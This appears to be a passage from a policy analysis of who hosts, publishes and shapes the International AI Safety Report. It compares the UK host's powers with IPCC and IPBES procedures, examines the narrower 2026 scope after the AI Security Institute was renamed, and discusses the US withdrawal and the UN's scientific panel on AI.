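Countries with the fewest experts probably lose the most when a summit date shortens the review. India and Kenya have made a similar argument about the IPCC, and both also nominate members of the AI Report's panel. Neither is known to have complained about the AI Report's deadlines. They may have had enough time, or may have thought it pointless to object because the summit date was already fixed.

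## Publication: who owns, releases and can withhold the text

The 2024 rules give the Chair of the AI Report the final decision on its text and give the Crown, meaning the UK government, the copyright. They do not cover who releases an edition to the public or who presents it through forewords, press releases and launch events.

| | The AI Report | IPCC and IPBES |
|---|---|---|
| Owns the text | The Crown | Each body owns its own reports |
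| Approves it | The Chair | Member governments, with authors present |
| Releases it | No published rule; at first DSIT's pages, now a separate website | Each body, once governments have approved the summary |
| Presents it | The Chair, ministers, DSIT and Mila | Mainly the elected scientists and heads of UN organisations |

A host can have one of these powers without the others. The UK could own the copyright and have no effect on the findings. If its staff controlled the website, it could delay an edition even without owning the text.

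### Crown ownership and the open licence

In British law, Crown copyright covers what civil servants write as part of their jobs. "Crown owned" copyright usually means that someone else wrote the text and transferred the rights to the Crown. Bengio's interim version carried the notice "Crown copyright 2024". The notice became "Crown owned 2025" in his first full edition and kept this form in the February 2026 edition by Bengio and colleagues.

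The newer wording is more accurate because most of the writers work for universities and research institutes. They presumably transferred their rights in writing, as British law requires, but the terms do not appear to be public. The 2024 rules gave the Crown ownership of only the first two publications, so its claim to the other three probably rests on agreements with the writers.

DSIT also includes the Report in its own research series, where the interim version is number 9 for 2024 and the first full edition is number 1 for 2025.

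The Crown owns the copyright, but every edition so far carries the Open Government Licence, which allows almost any reuse. The National Archives' *Open Government Licence for public sector information* covers copyright that the Crown acquired from others, and permits people to copy, distribute and adapt the material. The licence is worldwide, free of charge and perpetual, according to the copy in a software licence catalogue, ScanCode LicenseDB's *U.K. Open Government License for Public Sector Information v3.0*. Users must credit the source and must not imply that the government endorses them.

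A ministry in Nairobi could therefore translate the chapter on cyberattacks into Swahili, post it without asking DSIT, and keep it online even if DSIT later deleted its own copy. An industry group could also publish an abridged version without the passages on job losses, provided it credited the original and claimed no official status. The IPCC is stricter and expects people to ask permission to reuse more than short excerpts and a few figures.

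DSIT could choose different terms for a future edition. The National Archives said in reply to an information request that public bodies decide for themselves whether to apply the licence, and that it does not check how they use it. But DSIT could not withdraw the permission it has already given for the existing editions. All five publications are also on arXiv, an American repository for research papers, so the UK could not easily remove them from public access.

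### The move to a separate website

When the government moved the first full edition from GOV.UK, its official website, to a separate site, it marked the old page as withdrawn and added a note that "updates and future reports will be published" at the new address. The old page still lists the documents, though the word "withdrawn" might alarm a reader who missed the note. On 22 October 2025, a week after the first key update came out, the government also added a link to the new site on its page for Bengio's interim version.

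The move makes the Report look less like a British government publication. Its practical effect depends on who runs the new site, and neither of the government's pages names the operator. The secretariat probably manages it, since publishing is part of its job, but the work could be done by staff at the Institute, staff at Mila, or a contractor. Whoever controls the site's address and passwords could publish a finished edition within minutes or stop others from publishing it there.

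The first full edition listed a DSIT mailbox for enquiries, and in it Bengio also directed questions about the content to the Scientific Lead, Sören Mindermann, who was then at Mila. The 2026 edition lists only the DSIT mailbox, so all official enquiries now go to the host.

The timing of translations can favour some readers even when the text itself is unchanged. The government's page for the 2025 edition by Bengio and colleagues offers the executive summary in Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian and Spanish. These versions appeared on 18 February 2025, almost three weeks after the English text and a week after the Paris summit. Officials who worked in French may have received a translation earlier by other routes. If not, they had to prepare for the summit from the English text. The delay was more likely due to staffing than to policy.

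### Ministers' forewords and the launch

In their forewords to the three main editions, British ministers each "presented" the Report to readers. The two key updates had only the Chair's foreword. The November 2025 *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) carried the same Crown ownership notice and DSIT mailbox as the full editions, so the secretariat can evidently publish without a ministerial foreword.

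Forewords can be in tension with the rule that the Report must be neutral on policy. In the 2026 edition, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw called fair access to computing power and data "essential" and wrote that gaps in risk management must be closed "alongside innovation". The British minister, Kanishka Narayan, renewed the UK's commitment to institutions including the AI Security Institute, the Report's host. Both signed as ministers, so a careful reader will not mistake their opinions for the scientists' findings. But their forewords come before the evidence, so people who read only the opening will see them.

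The heads of WMO and UNEP write forewords to IPCC reports, so it is normal for a host to introduce an assessment. But they lead international organisations, whereas a British minister belongs to a party that has to win elections.

The launch of the first full edition was more bound up with national politics. In the UK government's press release, Peter Kyle, then the Secretary of State, linked AI to his government's domestic programme, the "Plan for Change", and wrote that the UK was "already at the forefront" of building consensus on responsible AI. Mila's *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025), a separate announcement from Montreal, presented the edition as the work of Bengio and his experts, with DSIT in support. Both announcements called the Report a global handbook on AI safety, so the two press offices had probably coordinated.

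A week after the interim version appeared, the AI Security Institute listed it as "Product 3" in an account of its own work and wrote that "we published" it. The Institute's parent department had published it, but readers had to work out for themselves that the writers were independent.

Other governments also help present the Report. According to the government's list of the panel that advises Bengio, members are to "share and promote the findings" at home. They are expected to do so even though they could only comment on the text, not approve it.

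### The confidentiality exception

Paragraph 3 of the UK government's 2024 rules requires an open and publicly known process, "subject to any government confidentiality and security classification issues". This exception applies to the process, not the finished text, and gives the host no express right to cut a passage or withhold an edition.

The exception could still cover a lot of material. The Institute might want to keep unpublished test results secret, or a government might send comments on condition that they are not released. Officials could also use the exception to protect correspondence about why a country replaced its nominee. The phrase "any government" may extend it beyond the UK, so that China or France could invoke it. The rules do not specify who decides whether information qualifies or require anyone to record the decision. In practice, DSIT would probably decide for papers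 in its own files.

Suppose the Institute tests an unreleased model, finds that it could help a novice attack a power grid, and classifies the result. The writer of the chapter on cyberattacks has no security clearance, so she relies on public studies and concludes that the evidence is limited. Her conclusion is honest but out of date, and someone in the same department as the secretariat knows it. If a colleague hinted at the result, she might choose stronger wording, but readers would have no source to check. Paragraph 7 of the rules requires transparency about sources, so she could not properly rely on the classified result.

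Secrecy might be right here, since publishing the details could help an attacker. An assessment hosted elsewhere would also lack the result, but the Report's host produces some of the most relevant secret evidence and can decide which parts become citable.

No use of the exception seems to be on public record. Bengio and colleagues do not mention it in their account of how they prepared the 2026 edition. The government promises "openness of process" on its page about the rules for Bengio and his panel, but does not mention it there either. Officials would have no duty to announce that they had used the exception to keep comments private, so the lack of any mention is weak evidence that nobody has.

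### If the host refused to publish

No edition is known to have been withheld, so this case is invented. Bengio approves the final text in mid-January, a month before a summit. One chapter includes evidence that a company's safeguards are poor. British ministers are about to announce a large investment by that company, and DSIT tells the secretariat not to release the Report.

Bengio could reply that the rules require the secretariat to deliver the Report on time. He would have a good argument but could not appeal, because no plenary or appeals body oversees the host. He could write to the panel, whose members should already have a near-final version. More than 30 governments and organisations would then know that DSIT was withholding a text they had read. He could also tell the press. In 2026, companies, civil society groups and senior advisers reviewed a draft as well, so someone else might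 leak it first.

He could try to publish the text himself from Montreal, where his colleagues at Mila probably have the files, but he might infringe the Crown's copyright. The Open Government Licence would not protect him, even if the finished document carried the usual notice. *OGL user guidance*, from Bridgend Council in Wales, explains that the licence does not cover information that nobody has published or disclosed under access laws. The licence therefore makes it very hard for the host to suppress an edition, but only after its release.

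Whether the Crown already owned the text would depend on the writers' agreements. If the writers had transferred their rights when they joined, the Crown would own each chapter as soon as it was written. If the transfer took effect only on publication, the writers would still own their chapters and could release them together. An outsider cannot tell which arrangement applies.

Ministers would hesitate to sue even with a strong legal claim, because a lawsuit would bring the report far more readers than a quiet release would. They would also have to ask a court in Britain or Canada to stop a famous scientist from publishing a safety report that their own government had called independent.

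Copyright also protects wording but not facts, so Bengio and the writers could produce a new text with the same findings from the same published research. That might take months, and the new text would miss the summit. It would also appear without the panel's involvement, so governments might give it less weight.

All this makes a flat refusal unlikely to succeed. A sensible official would more likely rely on small delays, such as a late ministerial signature, which Bengio would find harder to protest in public.

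The IPCC's hosts have much less opportunity to withhold the text. Governments approve the summary for policymakers in a session with authors present, and the IPCC normally releases it at a press conference within days. A WMO official who wanted to withhold it would have to justify the decision to delegations that had just agreed on every sentence.

### Line-by-line approval at the IPCC and IPBES

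The IPCC's scientists draft each summary for policymakers from the longer report, and governments send written comments. Government delegates and authors then meet for about a week. The scientist chairing the meeting puts a sentence on a screen and asks for objections. A delegate may propose different wording, and the relevant chapter's authors say whether the evidence supports it. If the delegates cannot agree, a smaller group negotiates and returns with a compromise. The sentence is approved only when no government maintains an objection.

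Governments instead "accept" the long chapters as a whole, which means they consider the chapters a balanced account without having discussed each line. IPBES follows much the same procedure for its own summaries and chapters.

One of the best-documented changes came in Berlin in April 2014, when governments approved the summary of a report on ways to limit climate change. The scientists' draft included figures that grouped countries by income and showed how each group's emissions had grown. Several developing countries objected because the categories might affect negotiations over who should cut emissions. The figures were removed from the summary, but the data stayed in the full report.

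Robert Stavins, an economist who co-led the chapter on international cooperation, complained to the working group's co-chairs in a public letter. He said governments accepted the summary's section on that subject only after removing almost three quarters of it, and suggested that the result was really a summary by policymakers. He did not claim that governments had made the scientists write anything false, and he defended the underlying chapter, which governments had not changed.

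What happened in Berlin supports the view that government approval weakens scientific control. Delegates could not insert claims that the authors rejected, but they could delete accurate statements they found inconvenient. A minister who read only the summary would not know what had been deleted.

The contrary view is that governments commit themselves to findings by approving them. In Madrid in 1995, IPCC delegates spent hours on a sentence about whether people were changing the climate. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait resisted strong wording, but the delegates agreed that the evidence suggested "a discernible human influence on global climate". A government that had accepted this sentence could not easily dismiss it later as the opinion of a few scientists. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) likewise attributes the IPCC's credibility partly to the deep involvement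 of governments, though it refers to their role in choosing experts and setting the scope.

The commitment can be weak. In October 2018 governments approved the summary of a report on the effects of 1.5°C of warming. Two months later, at the UN climate talks in Katowice, the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait refused to let the conference "welcome" the report and wanted only to "note" it. But they did not reopen the science sentence by sentence, and their refusal drew criticism partly because they had already approved the text.

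The AI Report has no approval session. Its panel gives "technical feedback only", a phrase Bengio had already used in the October 2025 key update, and the Chair decides the wording. Every edition carries a disclaimer that the text does not represent (in the newer version, does not "necessarily" represent) the views of the governments that supported it. The findings therefore bind the UK no more than they bind other governments, such as Chile's.

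Countries nominated experts for the Report and supported the work, but none endorsed its contents. Even Bommasani, who has helped write all three main editions, described it as having "the endorsement of 30 nations". He also argued that the Report should keep to reviewing evidence and leave the search for scientific consensus to NeurIPS, a large AI research conference. In his view, the AI summits are too entangled with international politics to do that job.

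The United States illustrates the advantage of publishing without government approval. The January 2025 edition listed a US Commerce Department official on its panel, but the 2026 edition's list does not include the United States. TIME reported on the day of the 2026 edition's release that Washington had withheld its support. Under the IPCC's procedure, an American delegation that took part could have blocked sentences about the risks of American companies' products. Bengio and colleagues published without American agreement. The drawback was that the government with the most influence over those companies had no stake in the findings.

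Without an approval step, the AI Report also depends more on its host's good behaviour. In an IPCC session, 195 governments can see what changes and who asked for it, but no comparable group observes the AI Report's staff passing comments to the writers.

### What could check the claim of no influence

The government's claim of "no industry or government influence over the content" of the 2025 edition is wrong if taken literally. The same web page says that industry leaders gave input during a review, and that the Chair and writers included it "where needed". In his foreword to that edition, Bengio thanked companies and civil society groups for feedback that made the text more comprehensive. In the interim version, he credited the government-nominated panel with helping to shape the scope.

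All of that is influence, and an assessment that ignored its reviewers would be worse. The government presumably meant that neither companies nor ministers could dictate the content. This weaker claim may well be true, and it matches the Chair's own assurances.

Outsiders could test an assessment's independence if they had the drafts, the reviewers' comments and the writers' replies. The IPCC publishes all three on its website after it completes a report. Its 2021 report on the physical science of climate change received 78,007 comments. Anyone can look up what Saudi Arabia or a British university asked for, read the reply, and compare the drafts to see what changed. IPBES also publishes its review comments with the replies.

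The AI Report does not appear to publish its drafts or review comments. The government's pages for the interim version and the first full edition offer only the reports and translations of the executive summary. The 2026 edition names its reviewers, so readers can learn that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the Ada Lovelace Institute commented, but not what they asked for or whether they got it. The UK government cited the IPCC as a model when it announced the 2024 rules, but those rules omit the IPCC's practice of publishing drafts and review comments, which would do most to support the comparison.

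A few partial checks exist. The interim version serves as a public draft of the first full edition, so anyone can compare the two to see what changed, but not who asked for the changes. The interim version's two notes of dissent are the only panel comments known to be public.

Anyone may also ask DSIT for the comments under Britain's Freedom of Information Act, which applies to government departments. The department could refuse if disclosure would harm relations with other countries, or if a reviewer had supplied the comments in confidence. Still, the right to request them is one advantage of having a national government as host, because UN bodies are not subject to any country's information law.

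Publishing the comments would have drawbacks. Panel members whose comments would appear under their country's name might clear each one with their ministry, and companies might say less about weaknesses in their products. The secretariat would also need time to prepare the files. But the IPCC manages to publish far more comments, and it keeps drafts confidential until governments have accepted the report, so reviewers can speak fairly freely while the work is under way.

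To check the host's own part, outsiders would also need any summaries of the comments that the secretariat had given the writers.

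## The renamed Institute and the Report's narrower scope

In February 2025 ministers renamed the Institute and told it to concentrate on security. A year later, Bengio and colleagues published an edition of the AI Report without the earlier sections on bias, the environment, privacy and copyright. The host may have caused the change of scope, or the two events may be unrelated. Outsiders could suspect the host's influence in either case, so the episode shows how perceived independence can differ from real independence.

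### The Institute's new mission

Peter Kyle, then the Secretary of State at DSIT, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, days after the Paris summit. According to the UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the Institute would study serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". A new team would research criminal misuse with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, and the Institute would work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory.

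Kyle said in the same release that the Institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had concentrated on security from the start. These claims are only partly true, because the founding paper of 2023 listed biased outputs among the harms that the Institute would test for. Ministers therefore narrowed its remit, even if few of its staff had worked on bias.

Ten days later, Kyle (2025) explained the decision in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons science committee. He wrote that DSIT would deal with bias and freedom of speech through other programmes. One of these, the Fairness Innovation Challenge, supports ways to reduce bias and discrimination in AI systems. DSIT therefore kept its work on bias but placed it outside the body that houses the Report's secretariat.

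The letter is also evidence of how directly a minister could set the host's priorities. Kyle wrote that he had "instructed the Institute" to take a leading role in testing AI models, whether open or closed. There is no known instruction about the AI Report, but he cited its January 2025 edition as a reason to prepare for future risks. That edition had warned that AI models themselves might cause harm without anyone misusing them. The Report may therefore have influenced the Institute's agenda, as well as the reverse.

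### What the 2026 edition left out

The tables of contents of the two full editions differ most in the chapter on risks.

| Subject | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Section | Section |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Section | Section |
| Loss of control | Section | Section |
| Labour markets | Section | Section |
| Human autonomy | No section | Section |
| Bias | Section | No section |
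| Environment | Section | No section |
| Privacy | Section | No section |
| Copyright | Section | No section |
| Gap between countries in AI research | Section | No section |
| Market concentration | Section | No section |

The six missing sections had filled about 38 pages. Sections on malicious use, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, take up 26 pages in both editions. Because the chapter shrank from 96 pages to 52, their share rose from about a quarter to a half. One of them was titled "Harm to individuals through fake content" in the earlier edition by Bengio and "AI-generated content and criminal activity" a year later. The new title is closer to the Institute's new work on crime, though it also describes fraud and blackmail more accurately.

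In a footnote, Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the 2025 edition had a wider scope and covered "issues such as bias, environmental impacts, privacy, and copyright". Their list omits market concentration and the gap between countries in AI research. An official in Nairobi who wants to know whether Kenya can develop its own AI systems might regret losing the section on that gap more than the one on copyright. The new edition still touches on the subject, reporting in its opening pages that probably less than 10% of people use AI across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

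Bengio writes in his foreword that, after "extensive consultation", the team narrowed the scope to "emerging risks", meaning risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. He argues that rigorous analysis is especially valuable there because uncertainty is high, and that a narrower Report complements other efforts, including the UN AI panel. Elsewhere in the opening pages, he and his colleagues cite the declaration governments issued at Bletchley, which emphasised safety risks at the frontier. But it also recognised wider effects on human rights, fairness and privacy, so it could support either scope.

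The definition of emerging risks does not settle which subjects belong in the Report. The Report still covers fake intimate images, which criminals can make without the most advanced models, but it dropped bias, even though the most advanced models can treat people unfairly because of their sex or race. Under the 2024 rules, the Chair decides where the frontier is, with advice from the secretariat.

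### Did the host narrow the scope?

The secretariat's advisory role gave the host an opportunity to influence the Report's scope, even without a request from a minister. Staff at a security institute might have suggested concentrating on cyberattacks and biological weapons because their colleagues knew those subjects well. If the host influenced the scope, we would expect the Report to keep security subjects and drop those that the Institute had given up or that troubled ministers.

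Bias fits this prediction closely, because the government had excluded it from the Institute's work when planning for the new edition began. Copyright fits too, because in December 2024 the government had proposed letting AI companies train models on copyrighted works unless the owners opted out. Musicians, writers and publishers campaigned against the plan, and in the first half of 2025 the House of Lords repeatedly voted to add protections for them to a data bill that DSIT was taking through Parliament. Another section on copyright infringement could have given the department's critics more material.

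The government may also have had a reason to want the environmental section removed. In January 2025 it had announced plans to greatly expand AI computing capacity in Britain, and large data centres use a lot of electricity and water. It is harder to see why ministers would have wanted the privacy section removed.

Having a motive does not mean that DSIT acted on it. The writers had finished the section on copyright before DSIT opened its public consultation on the disputed proposal, so the department would have had to interfere with a completed text. Still, it published the inconvenient section in the January 2025 edition while the consultation was open.

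The section on labour markets is the best evidence that the host did not influence the Report's scope. Employment is not part of the Institute's security mission, and evidence that AI destroys jobs is awkward for a government that wants businesses to adopt AI quickly. Ministers trying to remove unwelcome subjects would have had at least as much reason to remove this one. The writers also added a section on human autonomy, which has little to do with national security, but this is weaker evidence because the Institute studies how AI systems influence people.

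Bengio's own judgement explains these choices more easily. He has warned for years that people could lose control of advanced AI. In July 2026, as co-chair of the UN AI panel, he said that science could not guarantee that more capable systems would not cause catastrophic harm. A Chair with these concerns would probably keep loss of control and weapons as topics, and might well add human autonomy. He could also regard large job losses as a result of rapid progress in frontier AI.

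However, Bengio had included bias, privacy and copyright in earlier versions, so his general views do not explain why he dropped them in 2026. He may have wanted a shorter text. He said the year's changes made the Report "more useful and accessible", and its conclusion starts on page 146, compared with page 214 the year before. But the bias section was only about eight pages long, and a two-page summary would have saved most of that space.

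The Chair's judgement is also hard to separate from the host's preferences. The UK chose him in 2023, when his concerns about advanced AI were well known, and he advises the Institute as a board member. If he and the Institute's staff agreed that frontier risks deserved more attention, the staff had no need to press him. The Report would then have been much the same under an indifferent host, so it would have been independent even though it looked like the host's choice.

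The explanation Bengio and colleagues give most explicitly for the narrower scope is a division of labour with the UN. If they are right, the UN AI panel should cover what the Report dropped. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) lists seven areas in the panel's first report, including environmental effects and human rights. Bias and privacy would probably come under human rights. Copyright does not appear in the names of the seven areas, though the panel may discuss it under economics or culture.

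The UN panel also covers economic effects, individual autonomy and security, all of which Bengio and colleagues kept in the Report. If they had strictly divided subjects with the panel, they would have left at least jobs and autonomy to it. The panel's existence can therefore explain why they felt able to drop some subjects, but not why they kept others. They also wrote before the panel had published anything, so they could only guess what it would cover in detail.

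### The order of events

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2024 | UN members adopt the Global Digital Compact, which provides for a scientific panel on AI |
| 29 January 2025 | The first full edition of the AI Report comes out with the wider scope |
| 14 February 2025 | Kyle announces the Institute's new name and mission |
| February–July 2025 | Bengio and his advisers plan the next edition |
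| May 2025 | Researchers comment on a first draft of the UN panel's terms |
| 26 August 2025 | The UN General Assembly creates the panel |
| 3 February 2026 | The second full edition comes out with the narrower scope |

Planning for the next edition began in the same month as the renaming. On its own, this is weak evidence that one caused the other, because the team had published the previous edition at the end of January and would have started planning the next one anyway. But the renaming came early enough that the secretariat's advice could have reflected the new mission.

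The UN dates are compatible with a division of labour, because Bengio and his advisers could have expected a broad UN assessment while they were choosing subjects, though they could not have known its final terms. According to the United Nations, the General Assembly created the panel by consensus on 26 August, after the planning phase had ended. But governments had committed themselves to a panel the year before, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), a set of recommendations from May, responds to a draft already in circulation.

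Researchers had also suggested something similar before the renaming. *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a March 2025 review of proposals, cites a 2024 paper by Hadrien Pouget and Claire Dennis, who wanted the UN panel to cover AI's benefits as well as its risks so that more countries would take part. The review found that many researchers also wanted the AI Report to continue, with a focus on the risks of advanced AI. A Claire Dennis worked in the Institute's secretariat on the January 2025 edition. If she is the same person, someone in the secretariat had thought about the two bodies' roles before ministers changed the Institute's mission.

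The most likely explanation is that Bengio wanted to concentrate on frontier risks and the coming UN panel made it easier to drop other subjects. This fits the Report's contents and the dates without assuming any pressure from the host. But the secretariat may have encouraged him, and its advice could have affected the Report's coverage of bias or copyright even if it didn't affect the coverage of labour markets.

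The public record shows what changed, when, and what reasons Bengio gave, but not who first proposed the narrower scope. In the opening pages of the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues do not name the people they consulted or describe their answers. According to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, the Expert Advisory Panel helps shape the Report's scope. If so, other governments' nominees may have supported the change, although at least one of them, Ireland's Ciarán Seoighe, asked in 2024 for more topics, including human rights.

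A few internal papers could settle much of this. An outline from January 2025 that already omitted bias would almost rule out the renaming as the cause. A staff memo recommending that the Report drop bias because the Institute no longer studied it would suggest that the renaming was the cause.

### How outsiders judged the host

*Knowledge Systems for Sustainable Development* (Cash and colleagues, 2003) argues that sound research sometimes fails to influence environmental policy because an assessment needs relevance (which the paper calls salience) and legitimacy as well as credibility. An assessment is credible if its evidence and arguments are scientifically adequate, and relevant if it helps with decisions its readers face. It is legitimate if people believe the process was unbiased and treated differing views and values fairly. Improving one of these qualities often weakens another.

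Perceived independence is mostly a matter of legitimacy. The Institute's testing expertise can make the AI Report more credible and relevant, but its place in one government makes the Report less legitimate to some readers. The narrower scope could make the Report more relevant to a minister preparing for cyberattacks but less relevant to an official who regulates hiring software. That official may also wonder who decided to leave out discrimination.

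Most published criticism concerns the Institute itself rather than its work as the Report's host. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a comparison of systems for governing AI, rates the Institute's legitimacy as "strained" because ministers created it without legislation and its mandate shifted twice in 15 months. The paper rates its accountability as adequate because the Institute publishes its evaluations and some of its testing software. These ratings suggest that researchers can trust much of the Institute's technical work and still worry about how easily ministers can redirect it.

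In July 2026 ministers announced that they would divide DSIT's functions among other departments and move the Institute again, this time to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. The AI Security Institute now describes itself as part of the Cabinet Office. All five of the Report's publications came out before the announcement, so the move cannot explain the narrower scope. But the Report's host is now in the department that leads the adoption of AI across the civil service. The announcement did not mention the Report's secretariat, which has presumably moved with the Institute.

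Civil society groups objected mainly to the Institute's closer ties with defence and security. The AI Now Institute said in its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* that the partnership with the defence laboratory signalled a turn towards military and national security uses of AI, which carry significant risks of their own. UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* quoted Michael Birtwhistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, as saying the government appeared to be "pivoting away from 'safety' towards 'national security'".

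The Ada Lovelace Institute criticised the host's new direction but still reviewed the 2026 edition of the AI Report, as it had the previous one, so it evidently thought the process worth its time. Several senior advisers with an interest in AI's effects on rights and fairness also stayed, including Alondra Nelson, who had led work on a "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights" at the White House, and Susan Leavy. Their staying does not prove that they agreed with the narrower scope, since they may have disliked it and wanted to influence what remained.

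In the Fortune article *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, Meyer (2025) connected the Institute's new name with a government agreement to explore uses of Anthropic's AI in public services. The connection was easy to make because both were announced in the same press release. Computing's *UK’s AI Safety Institute drops ‘safety’* linked the change to Britain's refusal to sign the Paris summit's declaration. It also wrongly reported that the Institute would drop its focus on "the risks of AI", when the Institute had said it would concentrate on the most serious ones.

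Reactions to the Report itself have been friendlier, but many repeat its own account. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026* (2025), a web page the department later updated for the new edition, describes the writers as independent experts. The law firm Trowers & Hamlins noted the narrower focus and wrote that the Report "maintains editorial independence". The Chinese state newspaper China Daily quoted Bengio and one of his lead writers and explained that the Report makes no specific policy recommendations. None of them appears to have investigated the host's role, so their descriptions are better evidence of the Report's good reputation than of its independence.

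Even a friendly reader can mistake whose Report it is. In *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety*, Ali called the 2025 edition a "U.K. government report". The article was Princeton University's account of its own researchers' contributions, and Ali had no apparent reason to play down their independence.

British politicians tend to judge the Institute by its expertise. In November 2026 *Guardrails for growth*, a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, called it "an internationally recognised centre of expertise" in testing and research. The committee also asked for evidence on how Britain could secure a global convention on AI safety during its 2027 G20 presidency. If ministers adopt that aim, the British government, as host, will have a diplomatic reason to want an assessment that finds serious risks. Other governments might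 then scrutinise more closely who organises it.

None of these judgements comes from a survey of the officials who use the Report, so they do not show how common each opinion is. A useful survey would ask officials in the nominating countries who they think controls the text, and whether a different host would change their answer.

### The missing American nominee

The clearest sign of lost support is the absence of the United States from the Expert Advisory Panel in 2026. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary on Bengio's website, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) count 29 nominating countries, down from 30 for the previous edition. All the other countries stayed, including China. The 2026 edition refers to "over 30 countries and international organisations". This is correct because the UN, the EU and the OECD also nominate members, but readers could easily miss that a country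 had left.

The United States stayed on the panel that advises Bengio after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025 and after the UK renamed the Institute that February. The panel's list that July included a new American nominee, Abby Warren, a lawyer at the Commerce Department. In their October key update, Bengio and colleagues still described a panel from 30 countries. If that count was up to date, the United States probably withdrew between October and the following February.

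Bengio confirmed the decision when the 2026 edition came out. He said American officials had given feedback on earlier versions but declined to sign the final one. The Commerce Department did not answer a journalist's request for an explanation, so it is unclear whether the administration objected to the content or to international projects of this kind.

A general retreat is the more likely reason, given American policy in other areas. According to the German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?*, Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. In June 2025 the Commerce Department dropped "safety" from the name of its own AI institute. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) reported that the administration opposed working with international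 governing bodies on AI frameworks, though it was still talking to allies.

The administration was also reserved about the UN's work, which the UK does not host. The United States took part only at working level in the UN's AI dialogue in Geneva in July 2026, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. Its representative emphasised adoption and economic growth.

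There is no evidence that British hosting drove the United States away. In some respects, the UK had moved closer to American policy before the withdrawal. Like the United States, it had declined to sign the Paris declaration, and it had removed "safety" from its institute's name four months before the Commerce Department did the same with its own. If the narrower scope was partly meant to keep Washington involved, it failed, but no public source describes it that way.

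The United States could return without asking the host, because under the UK government's 2024 rules a country takes part by making its own nomination. Under the same rules, the panel's membership should come up for review after every AI summit.

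## Other possible homes and safeguards

The UK has promised to provide the AI Report's secretariat only until the participating countries agree on a long-term home. Paragraph 13 of the UK government's 2024 rules made the secretariat, which was staffed by British civil servants, responsible for exploring how to deliver reports after 2024, so its staff had to look for an organisation that might take over their work.

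British officials know what the work requires, so it made sense to consult them. But they might prefer an option that kept the work in London, and their ministers gain some prestige from hosting. If the secretariat had sent the nominating countries a note in 2024 describing the UN as "untested" and the Institute as "experienced", both descriptions would have been fair, but the note would still have favoured the host. A department short of money might have the opposite bias and recommend the first organisation willing to take over.

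The rules included an ambition to announce a plan before the January 2025 edition came out. Instead, the UK government announced in a press release on the day of publication that the UK would carry on for the time being. In the same release, the French minister Clara Chappaz called for the work to continue "in the long term in the general interest" but did not propose a home for it. The secretariat does not appear to have published a list of the options it considered.

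The government said talks at the UN and among national AI safety institutes would inform the choice. The UN has since created its own scientific panel, and the network of institutes has made the UK its coordinator, but neither the UN nor the network has taken over the AI Report.

### How the UN hosts its AI panel

On 26 August 2025, the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI through its resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and UN employees cannot join. Members must disclose conflicts of interest when they apply and throughout their term. The panel produces one report a year on the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI, plus shorter thematic briefs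 when its members see a need.

At their first meeting, on 3 March 2026, the members elected Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs. The resolution required one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. As Chair of the AI Report, Bengio has final authority over its text, but the resolution does not give the co-chairs the same authority.

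According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*, Amandeep Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, and his Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies coordinate the panel's secretariat. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for communications technology, and UNESCO also supply staff. They provide administrative and "other substantive support as requested by the Panel", but do not direct its scientific work. The panel's findings do not need the UN's approval.

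The staff therefore take requests from the scientists but answer to managers in three UN organisations. If the co-chairs, Bengio and Ressa, wanted every review comment in full and a manager preferred to send a summary, they could cite the FAQ in their support. The resolution would not settle the disagreement, because it only asks the Secretary-General to arrange "appropriate Secretariat support" and has no equivalent of the IPBES rule on accountability to the plenary.

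Gill's office also has a larger role than governments apparently intended. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* reported that governments were unwilling to give the office the secretariat and wanted to draw on several UN bodies with expertise in AI. The ITU and UNESCO take part, but the office coordinates the work. Someone had to do this, and the office was able to take the role because the resolution left the details open.

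According to the Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper, the three organisations that staff the secretariat also reviewed the candidates for the panel. More than 2,600 people had applied, so the reviewers decided who had a realistic chance. The Secretary-General, António Guterres, then recommended 40 names, and the General Assembly appointed them all. American officials complained about the "nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the panel. The complaint has some merit, because outsiders cannot see why the reviewers preferred one applicant to another. The AI Report's secretariat also advises on writers in private, without an open call or a vote by governments.

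The vote was 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The American representative called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Moving the AI Report to the UN would therefore make American support harder to regain, although the United States had already left the Report's Expert Advisory Panel while Britain was the host.

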